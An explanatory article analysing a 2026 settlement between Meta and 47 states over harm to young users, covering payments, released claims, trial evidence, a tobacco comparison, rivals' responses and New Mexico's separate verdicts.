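*Attorney General Jackley Announces SD to Receive Minimum $52 Million* (South Dakota Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists a minimum of $52,612,676 and a maximum of $73,480,057 for the state.

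The difference, $20,867,381, is the state's contingent money. For the signatories as a group, 30% of the main payment is contingent. If the same is true for South Dakota, its full share of the main payment is about $69.6 million, of which $48.7 million is guaranteed. The state's minimum is $3.9 million higher than that guaranteed amount, and the extra is presumably its part of the Cambridge Analytica money.

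South Dakota's minimum comes to $5.3 million a year if spread evenly over ten years, or less than $6 per resident annually. Its present value at a 5% discount rate is about $43 million. If YouTube and TikTok met the conditions and the states divided the matching sums in the same proportions, South Dakota would receive an extra $20.9 million from Meta and about twice that from YouTube and TikTok. Together, these contingent payments would exceed the guaranteed minimum.

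Other states' announced shares can't be ranked reliably because some include Cambridge Analytica money and others do not. New Jersey expects at least $525 million and Massachusetts at least $366 million, while Virginia's share is worth $353 million, according to The Korea Times.

California gets a share of the main payment but none of the $459.3 million in Cambridge Analytica money. According to a securities filing, Meta reached a separate settlement with California over consumer protection claims in December 2025, and a state court approved the deal in March 2026. The filing lists that settlement among the cases over Facebook's handling of user data, which probably explains why California was left out.

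### What the states may spend it on

The states have a lot of freedom in how they use the guaranteed money. Bansal and Hendrix report that it can go to after-school and summer programmes, digital wellness, youth mental health and other remedies. Meta describes the uses even more loosely, saying the money can fund online safety for young people "among other state priorities".

Who decides how the money is spent will depend on each state's law and politics. Hult (2026), in *South Dakota attorney general urges beefed-up consumer protection*, reports that Jackley, South Dakota's attorney general, wants legislators to choose but would like at least some of the money to go to consumer protection. That could help the state bring the next case against a large company, but a counselling service would do more for teenagers already struggling with their Instagram use.

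### The claims Meta no longer faces

Meta's main benefit is the release, the signatories' promise not to pursue the claims they have settled. It covers consumer protection claims over harm to young users, claims under COPPA (the federal children's privacy law), and the Cambridge Analytica claims. The settlement also spared Meta the rest of a trial that Bansal and Hendrix say was expected to last through October, with more of its executives and internal documents in front of a jury.

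The release does not cover claims brought independently by individuals, schools, school districts or other government bodies, according to JURIST. A parent in Ohio can therefore still sue Meta over an injury to a child, even though the state has settled. But only the participating governments can enforce the agreement, so that parent cannot sue Meta for breaking its terms, for example by failing to apply the night block.

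The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, also enforces COPPA, and the states cannot waive its claims. Meta has already paid the commission one penalty over Facebook's handling of user data, $5 billion in April 2020. States that did not sign the settlement also keep their claims. They include New Mexico, where a judge imposed a $25 billion penalty in October 2026 over Facebook's data practices.

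The release removes a large group of well-funded opponents, but Meta still faces a great deal of litigation. The release's value depends on how much a jury and the judge would have awarded the states, which is now unknowable. The Cambridge Analytica part looks cheap compared with the New Mexico penalty, though Meta could not have known that figure when it signed in August.

### Better terms from later deals

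The agreement also lets both sides benefit from better terms in later settlements. Large settlements often include such provisions, known as most-favoured-party clauses, because nobody wants to sign first and then see a hold-out get better terms.

The states that signed risk seeing Meta later offer more to a state that refused. If Florida, for example, went to trial and then settled for a one-hour limit that does not depend on the rivals, the signatories could seek the same limit for their own teenagers. This protects them, but it also makes Meta less willing to offer Florida more, because a concession to one state could spread to 47 others.

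Meta worries that the states will treat a competitor more leniently. If they later let TikTok settle for a three-hour limit, Meta could ask for similar terms instead of keeping its own users to two hours. The states therefore have a reason to insist on strict terms with TikTok, YouTube and Snap.

### Meta's right to challenge laws

Meta also keeps the right to challenge laws in court, so it can accept a two-hour limit under the judgment and still argue that a law imposing a similar limit is unconstitutional. This is a practical concern for the signatories because NetChoice, a trade group whose members have included Meta, has sued to block social media laws in Arkansas, Ohio and Utah, all of which signed the agreement.

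Meta is campaigning for legislation that would make app stores verify users' ages, but it is still free to sue over laws it opposes. Such a lawsuit could affect whether it keeps the contingent $5 billion. If a state passed a law imposing similar requirements on Meta's rivals, and Meta or its allies persuaded a court to strike it down, the rivals could remain without equivalent limits. Meta would then keep the $5 billion and the looser first-stage rules.

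## The attorneys general's case for settling

The states' trial was going fairly well, but they settled mainly to get changes sooner. They had already waited almost three years between filing their complaint and reaching trial, and a verdict was unlikely before October. Legal experts expected Meta to appeal any ruling against it, perhaps as far as the Supreme Court, according to NPR's *'Profits won.' The child safety trial against Meta kicks off* (2026). A child who was 14 when the states sued would probably have been an adult before the appeals ended. Rob Bonta, California's Democratic attorney general, promised that under the settlement Meta would make the changes within months, or "right now, no more waiting", as he put it in the California Attorney General's Office announcement.

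The attorneys general also argue that they got more than a judge would have given them. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, called the terms "well beyond what any court has ordered or is likely to order" in his office's *Attorney General Weiser announces historic settlement with Meta Platforms* (2026).

The settlement also reaches much further than a verdict would have. The Oakland trial covered the federal children's privacy claims and the consumer protection claims of only four states. Another 14 states were to have theirs heard in February, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Says States Seek $1.4 Trillion in Penalties* (2026), and 22 of the eventual signatories were not in the federal case. The states wanted a nationwide order, but Meta would surely have fought one that covered states with no claim before the court.

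Republicans and Democrats defended the deal in similar terms. States Newsroom's *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026) quotes Russell Coleman, Kentucky's Republican attorney general, as saying it was "never just about the money". He considers the parental controls a big win because parents had been at such a disadvantage against the technology, according to WUKY's *Kentucky AG says Meta settlement 'empowers parents'* (2026). Brian Schwalb, the Democratic attorney general of the District of Columbia, stressed that Meta was the first platform to agree to such broad reforms and predicted that others would follow.

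CommonWealth Beacon (2026) reported that Andrea Campbell of Massachusetts, a Democrat, called the settlement a "floor" and urged her state's legislature to go beyond it. States can still pass stricter laws and sue other companies, which helps answer the objection that the terms are weak. Campbell already has a case pending against TikTok.

### What the states set out to prove

Megan O'Neill, a deputy attorney general for California, told the court that Meta's business comes down to four verbs: "hook" users, "hold" them for as long as possible, "harvest" their data and "hide" the truth. The first two roughly match the states' unfairness claims. "Harvest" covers the claims under COPPA, the children's privacy law, and "hide" covers the claims that Meta deceived the public.

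O'Neill cited two internal documents to show that Meta set out to hook and hold teenagers. A 2016 email described teen time spent as Instagram's overall goal. "Long Term Retention: The Young Ones Are The Best Ones", a company study, found that the earlier people start using the platforms, the more likely they are to stay and bring in revenue. The study looked at children of about 10 to 12, who were too young to have an account under Meta's own rules.

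The June order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes many more documents. In a 2019 presentation on teenagers' wellbeing, Meta's researchers wrote that addiction was common on Instagram. Another document noted teenagers' sensitivity to dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward, and added that this "presents opportunities for us". Millions of teenagers used the apps between midnight and 4 a.m. in a typical week.

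Some of this evidence also helps Meta. In a 2023 presentation, its researchers reported that 56% of the teenagers they surveyed on Instagram found it hard to manage their time on social media. Those who said it interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete Instagram. Meta therefore had a commercial reason to reduce compulsive use, at least where it drove people away.

One employee called Instagram a drug, which is an opinion rather than a measurement. But what Meta's leaders knew when they reassured the public matters to the deception claims. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had both received a 2019 email about problematic use and growing evidence of Facebook's negative effects on wellbeing. Zuckerberg agreed under oath before trial that Meta knew problematic use was a real issue for a meaningful portion of its users.

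To win on COPPA, the states had to show either that Meta aimed at least part of its apps at children or that it actually knew it was collecting data from children under 13. On the first point, they cited an internal document that put the number of US children under 13 visiting Facebook's website each month at about 5 million. On the second, deliberately avoiding knowledge counts as having it. The states had a 2020 memo in which an employee warned that Meta had made enforcement against under-13s a low priority because the risk of holding such knowledge "incentivizes not knowing". O'Neill told jurors that when Meta found a child under 13 on Facebook, it disabled that account but left the child's connected Instagram account open.

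Meta replied that a suspicion about someone's age is not knowledge. Linked accounts can belong to different people, such as a parent and a teenager. Even a user who changes their birthday to one under 13 may be an adult. A Meta employee had reported that 70% of the accounts that did so seemed to be involved in fraud, and their owners apparently made the change to get Meta to delete the evidence. Gonzalez Rogers left the dispute for trial but pointed out that the 70% figure did not cover all of the accounts.

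### What the court heard

The states' first witness was Arturo Béjar, who worked at Meta from 2009 to 2015 and returned as a consultant on Instagram's wellbeing team from 2019 to 2021. *Instagram took ‘don’t ask, don’t tell’ approach to kids, former engineer testifies* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he described a "don't ask, don't tell" attitude to children under 13 and said he had found tens of thousands of them on Instagram. He said Meta had no targets for finding these children, while staff reviews and pay depended mostly on how many people used its products and for how long.

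Meta's lawyer Brian Stekloff asked Béjar on cross-examination whether he had solved any of the safety problems he worked on. According to NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026), Béjar said that none had been, although his colleagues were well qualified. His answer supports Meta's argument that the problems are hard, but it does not address his complaint that the company turned down improvements it knew how to make.

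George Volichenko, a former data scientist at Meta, testified that his team wanted "Take a Break", the reminder to stop scrolling, to be on by default for younger teenagers, but management refused. "The tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable," he said, referring to measures of how much people use the apps. *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature* (Ortutay, 2026) also describes a document about Meta's responses to regulation that the states showed to Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design. According to the document, the company sometimes accepts a fine and sometimes complies "in the most minimal or literal way possible". Fogu did not remember whether he had written it.

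Meta told the public in 2021 that more than 90% of teenagers who set the same reminder kept it on. In court, the states produced an internal document showing that at one point only 1.8% of teenagers used it at all. Mosseri confirmed that Meta had never disclosed this (NPR, *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta*, 2026). A parent who read only the 90% figure could easily have thought that the tool was protecting most teenagers. This is probably the best support for the deception claims from the trial's first days.

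Mosseri called the low figure "entirely moot" because Meta made the reminder a default in late 2024. The states' lawyer replied that Meta did this only after the states had sued. Mosseri also said there are "no silver bullets" and that many small measures have to add up.

Meta's opening statement made a similar argument. Its lawyer Paul Schmidt conceded that some children lie about their age and that some teenagers struggle to manage their time. He argued that the states were taking research out of context and that much of the case was a disagreement over how Meta should improve its apps and talk about them. His point about the research was reasonable, because a company that studies its products' harms will produce documents that look bad in court. The trial ended before Meta could present its own witnesses, so most of the testimony came from witnesses the states called.

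### What Meta stood to lose

Meta's position was difficult before anyone testified. The June ruling had rejected all seven of its arguments against the deception claims. The Next Web's *Opening statements begin in the biggest consumer protection case in the US* (2026) explains that the eight jurors in Oakland were only advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers would decide whether Meta was liable and what it had to do. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, thought she was leaning against the company and said in KQED's *Meta Faces Up to $1.4 Trillion Reckoning as Youth-Addiction Trial Opens* that its arguments were "just bouncing right off of her".

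The $1.4 trillion in KQED's title roughly equals Meta's entire market value, and news reports disagree on who calculated it. Meta disclosed the figure in July, saying four states were seeking it. The Next Web attributes the calculation to Meta's lawyers, while KQED and NPR attribute it to the states. Most likely the states supplied the method and Meta worked out the largest possible result. The states had told the court they were multiplying the fines in state law by the number of violations, which they based on how many young users Meta had affected. At the $20,000 per violation that The Next Web reports, $1.4 trillion implies 70 million violations. The four states have only about 60 million residents of all ages, so the calculation must have counted many young users more than once.

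O'Neill told Judge Gonzalez Rogers in August that the states were actually seeking closer to $193 billion in penalties. Meta had proposed $4 million. Gonzalez Rogers called the states' proposal extreme and Meta's underwhelming, so she would probably have chosen an amount far from both. The four states announced shares of the settlement that total roughly $3 billion to $4 billion, or about 2% of what O'Neill had asked for.

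An order to delete data could also have hurt Meta. If the states won on COPPA, they wanted Meta to delete everything it had collected from children under 13, along with any algorithms and models trained on that data. A Meta witness confirmed that the company trains its machine learning models on all users' data, although Meta says it excludes data from accounts awaiting deletion. Replacing those models might have disrupted its business more than a fine. California's summary of the settlement lists no such deletion.

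Zuckerberg was also likely to testify in open court, according to several news reports, though the states said on the first day that they had not decided whether to call him. Settling removed the risk that he would repeat his admission about problematic use in front of a jury and dozens of reporters.

Meta already knew it could lose before a jury. In March, jurors in Los Angeles found Meta and Google liable for negligently designing their products and awarded $6 million to K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman who said she became addicted to social media as a child. Meta's share was $4.2 million, and the company is appealing, according to a law scholar's analysis in DT Next.

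About 3,000 personal injury claims are pending across the industry. If Meta lost that many at $4.2 million each, it would owe $12.6 billion, slightly more than it has guaranteed the states. That is a worst case, because some plaintiffs will lose or drop out and some are mainly suing other companies. The settlement does not end those lawsuits, but it kept the states from adding weeks of evidence to the public record that other plaintiffs could use.

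### What the states stood to lose

The Los Angeles jury had to decide whether the apps harmed one woman, but for their unfairness claims the states had to show that particular features harmed young users in general. Because of Section 230, they could base those claims only on filters, time-management tools and multiple accounts. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank critical of the case, points out that the states could not have blamed compulsive use on the personalised feed, infinite scroll or notifications. This is a serious difficulty, because an endless feed is more likely than a filter to keep a teenager up until 3 a.m.

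The deception claims avoided much of this problem, since the states could win them by showing that Meta had misled people. But the natural remedy for a misleading statement is a penalty and an order to stop making it. A judge who found only deception might not have felt able to lock teenagers out of Instagram at midnight. This makes Weiser's claim about what a court was likely to order convincing, at least for the changes to the apps. In New Mexico, a judge who ruled against Meta still declined to order it to end infinite scroll or change its algorithms, citing Section 230 and the First Amendment.

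Any order Gonzalez Rogers made would have faced the same objections on appeal. The Ninth Circuit had refused to stop the trial on Section 230 grounds, but Meta could have raised the issue again after losing. It could also have argued that choosing how to arrange and recommend posts is speech. Meta would almost certainly have asked the appeals court to suspend the order during the appeal, and a reversal could have weakened every other state's case.

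The states also could not be sure how much money they would win at trial. Meta argued that the laws of 13 states require proof that the speaker knew a statement was false. It also disputed the states' estimate of its profits from heavy teenage use, arguing that their expert had not shown that those teenagers would have stayed away if Meta had behaved differently. The judge left these arguments for trial, where Meta might have won some of them.

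Settling therefore made sense for the states even if they expected to win in Oakland. It is less clear whether they could have held out for more. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a Stanford law professor, thinks both sides gained. She told NPR, in *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026), that some of the changes would have been hard to achieve through legislation and that the sum was "hardly a body blow" to Meta.

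### The comparison with tobacco

On the eve of the trial, Coleman said that attorneys general had beaten the tobacco and opioid companies and would do the same to Meta, according to the California Attorney General's *Ahead of Opening Statements, Attorney General Bonta Lays Out Case Against Meta* (2026). After the settlement, the Georgia Attorney General's *Carr Announces Largest Big Tech Settlement in History* (2026) called it the largest state consumer protection settlement outside the tobacco deals of the 1990s. That is true only if the ranking excludes the $26 billion that four drug companies agreed in 2022 to pay states and local governments over opioids.

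In November 1998 the four largest cigarette makers settled with 46 states, the District of Columbia and five territories. As with Meta, nearly every attorney general signed, the companies agreed to pay in annual instalments, and the states gave up their claims. The companies also accepted limits meant to protect young people, such as a ban on cartoon characters in cigarette advertising.

The tobacco settlement was far larger. The Next Web puts it at $206 billion over roughly the first 25 years, or more than $8 billion a year, compared with $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion a year from Meta. Consumer prices have about doubled since 1998, so even Meta's maximum is worth only around 4% of the tobacco total. The tobacco payments have no end date and depend on how many cigarettes the companies sell, whereas Meta's stop after ten years. The Meta deal is arguably better designed in that the states do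 not earn more when teenagers use its apps more.

Cigarette makers raised their prices to cover the payments, and higher prices discourage smoking, especially among the young. Nobody pays to use Instagram, so Meta's payments will not have that effect. Any benefit to teenagers has to come from the changes to the apps or from what the states do with the money.

The tobacco agreement did not require states to spend the money on preventing smoking, and most of it went elsewhere. The Meta agreement directs part of the money to purposes such as youth mental health, but states still have plenty of discretion over how to spend it. Colorado says its share will go directly to protecting children's mental health and safety. California's legislature and governor will decide how to spend much of the state's money for a similar purpose, while Massachusetts will put some of its share into its general budget.

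The tobacco companies also had to publish internal documents from the lawsuits online, and researchers have used them ever since. The scholar writing in DT Next regrets that the Meta settlement ended the public record early, with only part of the company's research on young users disclosed.

Both agreements give the states a financial reason to regulate companies that did not sign. The tobacco companies could pay less if they lost market share to outsiders, unless a state enforced a law making those outsiders set money aside for future claims, and the states passed such laws. Meta offers the states extra money if its rivals accept similar terms. But a teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can open TikTok, while smokers could not easily avoid the tobacco settlement's effects by switching brands, because the four cigarette makers that signed it sold nearly all the cigarettes in the country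 at the time.

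## Meta's case for one rule across all apps, and its rivals' answers

Limits on Instagram and Facebook don't apply to the other apps teenagers use, and both sides of the settlement accept this. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, acknowledged that the settlement's success depends on whether it creates a standard for the whole industry or changes only one company (Swift, 2026, *TikTok, YouTube, Snap hold key to ultimate success of US states' deal*).

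Meta goes further and argues that the limits will work only if its rivals copy them. On the day of the settlement, it published an *Open Letter to TikTok and YouTube to Join Us in Supporting Teens* (2026), writing that when teenagers are restricted on one app, "they simply move to another". CTech reported that Meta made the same appeal that weekend in full-page advertisements in leading US newspapers. Like the announcement, the letter leaves out Snap.

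### Do teenagers just switch apps?

Suppose a 15-year-old reaches Instagram's two-hour limit at 9 p.m., then opens TikTok, which offers much the same kind of video, and scrolls until midnight. The limit hasn't reduced the teenager's screen time or protected their sleep. It has only moved them to an app that may have weaker protections. Meta has also lost advertising revenue to a competitor that accepted no limit, which gives other companies a financial reason to refuse one. A rule that covers every app would solve both problems. This is why C.J. Mahoney, Meta's chief legal officer, said in Meta's announcement that "this framework will only work if all our peers join us".

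Teenagers use several apps. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey of Americans aged 13 to 17, 63% used TikTok and 57% used it daily, according to FOX6's *Wisconsin AG suing TikTok for damaging youth mental health*. In the same survey, 90% used YouTube, 61% Instagram and 55% Snapchat. At least 51% must therefore use both YouTube and Instagram, which means that at least five in six teenage Instagram users are also on YouTube. By the same arithmetic, the minimum overlap with TikTok is only about two in five, though the real figure is surely much higher.

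It is harder to show that the time a teenager loses on one app goes to another. Meta offered no evidence for this in its letter, but it had relied on some in an earlier case, in which the Federal Trade Commission accused it of holding an illegal monopoly. Meta replied that people treat TikTok and YouTube as substitutes for its apps. Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in November 2025, finding that people who cannot use Facebook and Instagram turn first to TikTok and YouTube. Part of the evidence came from outages. But that evidence covered users of all ages, and an outage suddenly cuts off the whole app for everyone, whereas a teenager locked out under the settlement has already had two hours and can still send messages.

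Experiments have had more mixed results. Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers (2022), in *Effects of restricting social media usage on wellbeing and performance*, limited half of a group of university students to ten minutes a day on Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat combined. Those students spent no less time on their devices overall, because they used instant messaging instead. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid American adults to give up Facebook for four weeks, which freed about an hour a day. Participants spent more time offline, for instance watching television or seeing friends and family, and did not use other social media more. Neither experiment studied school-age teenagers or restricted TikTok.

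Teenagers may also move to apps the rules don't cover. Shortly before Australia barred under-16s from the largest platforms in December 2025, smaller apps such as Yope and Lemon8 climbed the download charts there. The downloads suggest that some teenagers were looking for alternatives, but they don't show how long anyone stayed.

Meta is therefore probably right that many teenagers will switch, but "simply move" is too strong, because a limit on one company can help even if most of the lost time goes elsewhere. If a teenager who spends three hours a day on Instagram loses one hour, and 60% of it goes to TikTok, total use still falls by 24 minutes. The limit would be useless only if nearly all of the time moved. Collis and Eggers come closest to finding such a shift, but their students moved to messaging, which the settlement deliberately does not restrict.

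Even if Meta's rivals join, each app will have its own one-hour limit, so a teenager with Instagram, Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat could still spend five hours a day on them. Separate limits will achieve less the more readily teenagers switch between apps. A shared limit would suit Meta's argument better, but the settlement doesn't require one. Parents can already set one across several apps with Apple's and Google's phone controls.

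The argument is much stronger for the night block. If every large app closed at 10 p.m., a teenager could not get around the block by switching to another large app. Apps outside the agreement could still stay open, though. Bansal and Hendrix report that a new app counts only once it has at least 5 million teen users who spend at least 30 minutes a day on it for four months in a row. There are about 21 million Americans aged 13 to 17, so an app could attract almost a quarter of them without counting.

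### What Meta would gain

A common rule would remove the competitive disadvantage that Meta accepted in August. It might even bring Meta some users from its rivals. A teenager who now spends three hours a day on TikTok would lose two of them under a one-hour limit, and could spend part of that time on Instagram.

The argument also helps Meta in court. A lawyer told Fortune that Meta had claimed throughout the litigation that nobody can prove what caused a user's harm, because these users are on several platforms. Asking the other companies to take part fits that defence. Thousands of private lawsuits are still pending, and Meta would like the juries to see Instagram as one app among many.

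On the other hand, Meta would owe the states about $5.3 billion more if YouTube and TikTok met all the conditions, including the matching payments. That potential payment makes the campaign harder to dismiss as pure self-interest. Kelly Stonelake, a former Meta employee and whistleblower, told Bansal and Hendrix that she agreed with Meta about the need for an industry-wide standard but wondered why it had taken a court case for the company to support one.

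Meta has, however, opposed one law that would also apply to its competitors. California's Assembly Bill 1709, passed in September 2026, forbids platforms to give under-16s autoplay or a feed that uses their personal data to select posts. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. On 4 November Meta, Google and TikTok each sued to block it, according to IBTimes UK's *Google, Meta and TikTok Sue To Block California Law*. They argue that it violates the First Amendment and Section 230.

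Meta can support time limits and oppose a ban on personalised feeds without contradicting itself, but the lawsuit shows that it prefers uniform time limits to a uniform ban. The settlement keeps the personalised feed as the default and limits how long teenagers can use it, while California's law would take the feed away from younger teenagers altogether. Meta can't object to that law on the grounds that teenagers would switch to other apps, because every large platform would have to comply.

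### Who should check ages

Meta wants lawmakers to require app stores to verify users' ages and get a parent's approval before a teenager downloads an app. The stores would then pass the verified age to each app's developer. Meta argues that without this, teenagers will not get consistent protection across the many apps they use.

Under the proposal, a family could prove a child's age once instead of repeating the process for Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and each new app. Parents often set up a child's first phone, so the store is a natural place to ask them. An age signal from the store could also cover people who use an app without an account. Alabama complained that TikTok lets users avoid questions about their age by using it without an account, according to Khaleej Times' *TikTok faces stricter age checks, new usage limits under Alabama settlement* (2026).

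It would also move much of the work, expense and blame from Meta to Apple and Google, which run the two main app stores in the United States. Google owns YouTube, so one of Meta's largest competitors would pay for checks that Meta needs. If a store classed a 14-year-old as an adult, Meta could say it relied on the information it received.

In return, Meta would give up a defense it used against the states' COPPA claims, that a suspicion about someone's age isn't knowledge. It could hardly say that about a verified age from an app store.

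Utah and Texas passed laws of this kind in 2025. They can't solve the whole problem, because people also open Facebook in a browser and watch YouTube on a television. Bansal and Hendrix report that the agreement gives Meta a year to build its own system for telling children, teenagers and adults apart, so Meta can't wait for app stores to do it.

### YouTube's refusal

Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief executive, turned Meta down on 23 September, as Hutchinson (2026) reported in *YouTube refuses to join Meta settlement on teen harms*. Mohan told CNN that YouTube had invested in young people's safety "for a very long time" and would continue to do so. According to Yeni Şafak's *YouTube CEO rejects Meta's multistate child safety settlement*, he also pointed to controls that let parents limit time on Shorts, YouTube's short videos, and to the company's work with independent experts.

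He also called YouTube "a very different platform" from Meta's and said people increasingly watch it on household televisions, according to Albeu's *YouTube rejects Meta’s agreement on child safety*. YouTube used a similar defence in March, after a Los Angeles jury found it and Meta liable for harming a young woman. A spokesperson said the verdict was based on a misunderstanding of YouTube, which the company considers a streaming service rather than a social media site, according to Ekonomist's *YouTube’dan Meta’ya soruşturma resti*.

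The difference is real for some of what teenagers watch. A family television may have several viewers and one account, which makes a personal time limit awkward. But Meta's agreement already exempts videos of 22 minutes or more. If YouTube got the same exemption, a documentary or a full television episode would not count towards the limit. Shorts would still count, and they closely resemble Instagram's Reels.

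The existing controls on Shorts are also weaker than what Meta accepted, because a parent has to choose to use them. YouTube does more on autoplay, which it says is off by default for users under 18, while Meta's agreement leaves it on unless a teenager or parent turns it off.

Mohan didn't mention money in the remarks these outlets reported, but the price must matter. Calvert describes the settlement as an off-ramp for Google and TikTok, which can pay about $5.3 billion each and change their products, or face lawsuits that would probably cost millions in legal fees. Those fees are far smaller than the settlement, so YouTube's main concern is how much it might lose in court. It has little reason to worry so far, since its share of the $6 million verdict in Los Angeles was $1.8 million, less than half of Meta's, and it plans to appeal.

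### Snap's position

Snap, which makes Snapchat, was still silent two days after the settlement, as were YouTube and TikTok, Swift reported. Snap may be the easiest of the three to win over. Its profits are far too small to trigger a matching payment, and many teenagers use Snapchat mainly to message friends. If equivalent limits exempted direct messages, as Meta's do, Snap could keep messaging open day and night.

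Snap also has good reason to resolve its disputes with the states, several of which have sued it, including New Mexico, Florida and Utah. But if Snap joined alone, the states would get none of Meta's extra money and the limits on Instagram would not tighten. Snap would be restricting its own users while YouTube and TikTok could still delay doing the same.

### TikTok's deal with Alabama

TikTok chose to negotiate separately. In August it agreed to pay $400 million to end a federal lawsuit over children's privacy, according to PBS. On 25 September it settled with Alabama, three days before Alabama was due to become the first state to take its claims against TikTok to a jury. TikTok denied wrongdoing.

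Many of the limits in TikTok's Alabama settlement match those Meta accepted a month earlier. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, found some identical wording. CBS News' *TikTok settles Alabama lawsuit over youth safety concerns* lists the main limits, and Legal Reader's *TikTok Agrees to $116 Million Alabama Settlement* details the night-time rules and the payments.

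| | Meta, first stage | TikTok in Alabama |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers covered | Those in 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories | Those in Alabama |
| Daily limit | Two hours across Instagram and Facebook | Two hours |
| Night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | Midnight to 6 a.m. |
| Messages at night | Exempt from the block | Restricted even for teenagers with permission to use the app |
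| Prompts to pause | After 15 minutes of continuous use, and at 60 and 90 minutes | The same |
| Feed without personalisation | Optional | Optional |
| Guaranteed money | $12.1 billion over ten years | $116.2 million up front |
| Extra money depends on | Rivals accepting limits and making payments | Other attorneys general settling with TikTok |

TikTok's rule on night-time messages looks stricter than Meta's, but Keller considers TikTok's product commitments weaker overall. The two-hour daily limit is still a clear change. Since 2023 TikTok has given users under 18 a default limit of 60 minutes, but teenagers can opt out of it themselves.

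Of the $116.2 million, $14.2 million is for lawyers' fees and $2 million for the costs of the case. The other $100 million goes to the attorney general's office. CBS News expects it to fund youth mental health services and similar programmes, while Legal Reader notes that the settlement details do not specify a purpose.

Alabama could collect another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general reach qualifying settlements with TikTok within a set period. It would get about $55 million once 10 states have done so and about the same again after 10 more. The remaining $74 million or so would come in later stages, and Alabama would receive the full amount only if 40 other attorneys general settle. Alabama therefore has a financial interest in persuading other states to settle.

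If TikTok paid all 51 signatories to the Meta agreement as much per resident as it guaranteed Alabama, the total would be over $6 billion, more than the $5.3 billion it would need to match Meta's contingent payment. Other states can't count on that rate, because TikTok was days from trial in Alabama and may have paid extra for its first deal with a state. Still, the comparison suggests that $5.3 billion isn't far beyond what TikTok might pay.

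The deal could also weaken Meta's obligations in Alabama, which signed both agreements. If Keller is right about TikTok's terms, Meta might use its right to equal treatment to loosen some of its own terms in the state.

### New lawsuits against TikTok

Bonta warned that the states could sue TikTok and YouTube if they refused to adopt Meta's terms. Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, promised to use "every tool in our toolbox" to get the other companies to join, and in October she sued TikTok. KJZZ's *Arizona attorney general sues TikTok over teen addiction concerns* (2026) reports that her lawsuit claims TikTok's researchers had theorised in internal documents that its screen-time tools didn't work for teenagers, who lacked the self-control to use them. TikTok calls the lawsuit misleading and says it ignores the safety measures the company has introduced voluntarily.

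West Virginia also sued TikTok that autumn. Its investigators had set up one account as an adult and another as a 13-year-old girl. They reported that TikTok repeatedly showed the supposed child sexually suggestive videos but showed the adult mostly home improvement and local restaurants, according to WWNR's *West Virginia Attorney General Sues TikTok, Alleging Harm to Children*. Wisconsin sued on 18 November and Rhode Island on 23 November. Besides compulsive use, Rhode Island's complaint accuses TikTok of running an unlicensed virtual currency system through its live-streaming feature, which the state says exposes children to financial and sexual exploitation, according to National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #518*.

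All four states had signed the Meta agreement. By the time of the Alabama deal, at least 27 other states and the District of Columbia had sued TikTok, so the total is now at least 31. Khaleej Times reports that TikTok had by then settled every lawsuit picked for trial, including those brought by a Kentucky school district and five young plaintiffs. More state settlements therefore seem likely as trial dates approach.

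### How close the rivals are to joining

The conditions for industry-wide adoption are far from being met. YouTube has refused. TikTok has accepted limits in one state, Alabama, where its two-hour daily limit and midnight block match Meta's first stage. The contingent payment requires a one-hour limit and a block from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., so TikTok would fall short even if it extended the Alabama limits nationwide.

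Settlements look like the most promising route to adoption for TikTok, provided the states insist on tighter limits than Alabama did. YouTube would probably have to suffer a serious defeat in court or face a new law first.

Legislation is also uncertain. California's new law does not set the settlement's time limits, and the companies are trying to stop it. Virginia's 2025 law sets a default limit of one hour that parents can change, but it covers only under-16s, and the trade group NetChoice sued to block it. For one rule to cover all apps, Meta's competitors would have to accept much broader rules than California's or Virginia's, or lose a fight over them.

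James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Bansal and Hendrix that Meta's attempt to move the industry towards strict age checks and controls "might work". TikTok could well adopt them within a few years, but YouTube has much less reason to do so.

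## The case that the states settled for too little

Florida and New Mexico refused to settle with Meta, and several child-safety groups that welcomed the deal also thought the states should have got more. The critics' best evidence comes from New Mexico, which sued Meta on its own. In 2026 it won $942 million over child safety and then a $25 billion penalty over privacy. Meta says it will appeal both, so the state may end up with far less.

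Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, called the settlement "real progress" but had hoped it would match what his state had won in court, according to *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026). He named two gaps: the settlement does not ban romantic or sexual conversations between chatbots and minors, and it does less to stop adults from targeting children in private messages.

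### What New Mexico asked for and won

In 2023 New Mexico investigators created a fake profile of a 13-year-old girl, and adults soon sent it many sexual solicitations. The state sued Meta that December, accusing it of misleading the public about safety and designing its apps in ways that addicted children and exposed them to predators.

In March 2026 a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million. KSFR (2026) reports that the jury counted two violations for each of 37,500 users. The state wanted it to count all 207,800 monthly teenage users, which would have brought the penalty to more than $2 billion.

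Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard a second claim without a jury, that Meta had created a public nuisance. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right everyone shares, such as clean air. Meta compared itself to a polluting factory, arguing that a court can order a factory to stop its emissions but not to close. The judge accepted the comparison but ruled against Meta. In the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), he treated psychological harm and sexual exploitation as the pollution, which spread from the apps to families, schools, hospitals and the police.

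On 6 August Judge Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to repair the damage, including $420 million for treatment. The state's expert had proposed a 15-year programme, but the judge allowed five years and reduced the sum further because other social media companies share the blame.

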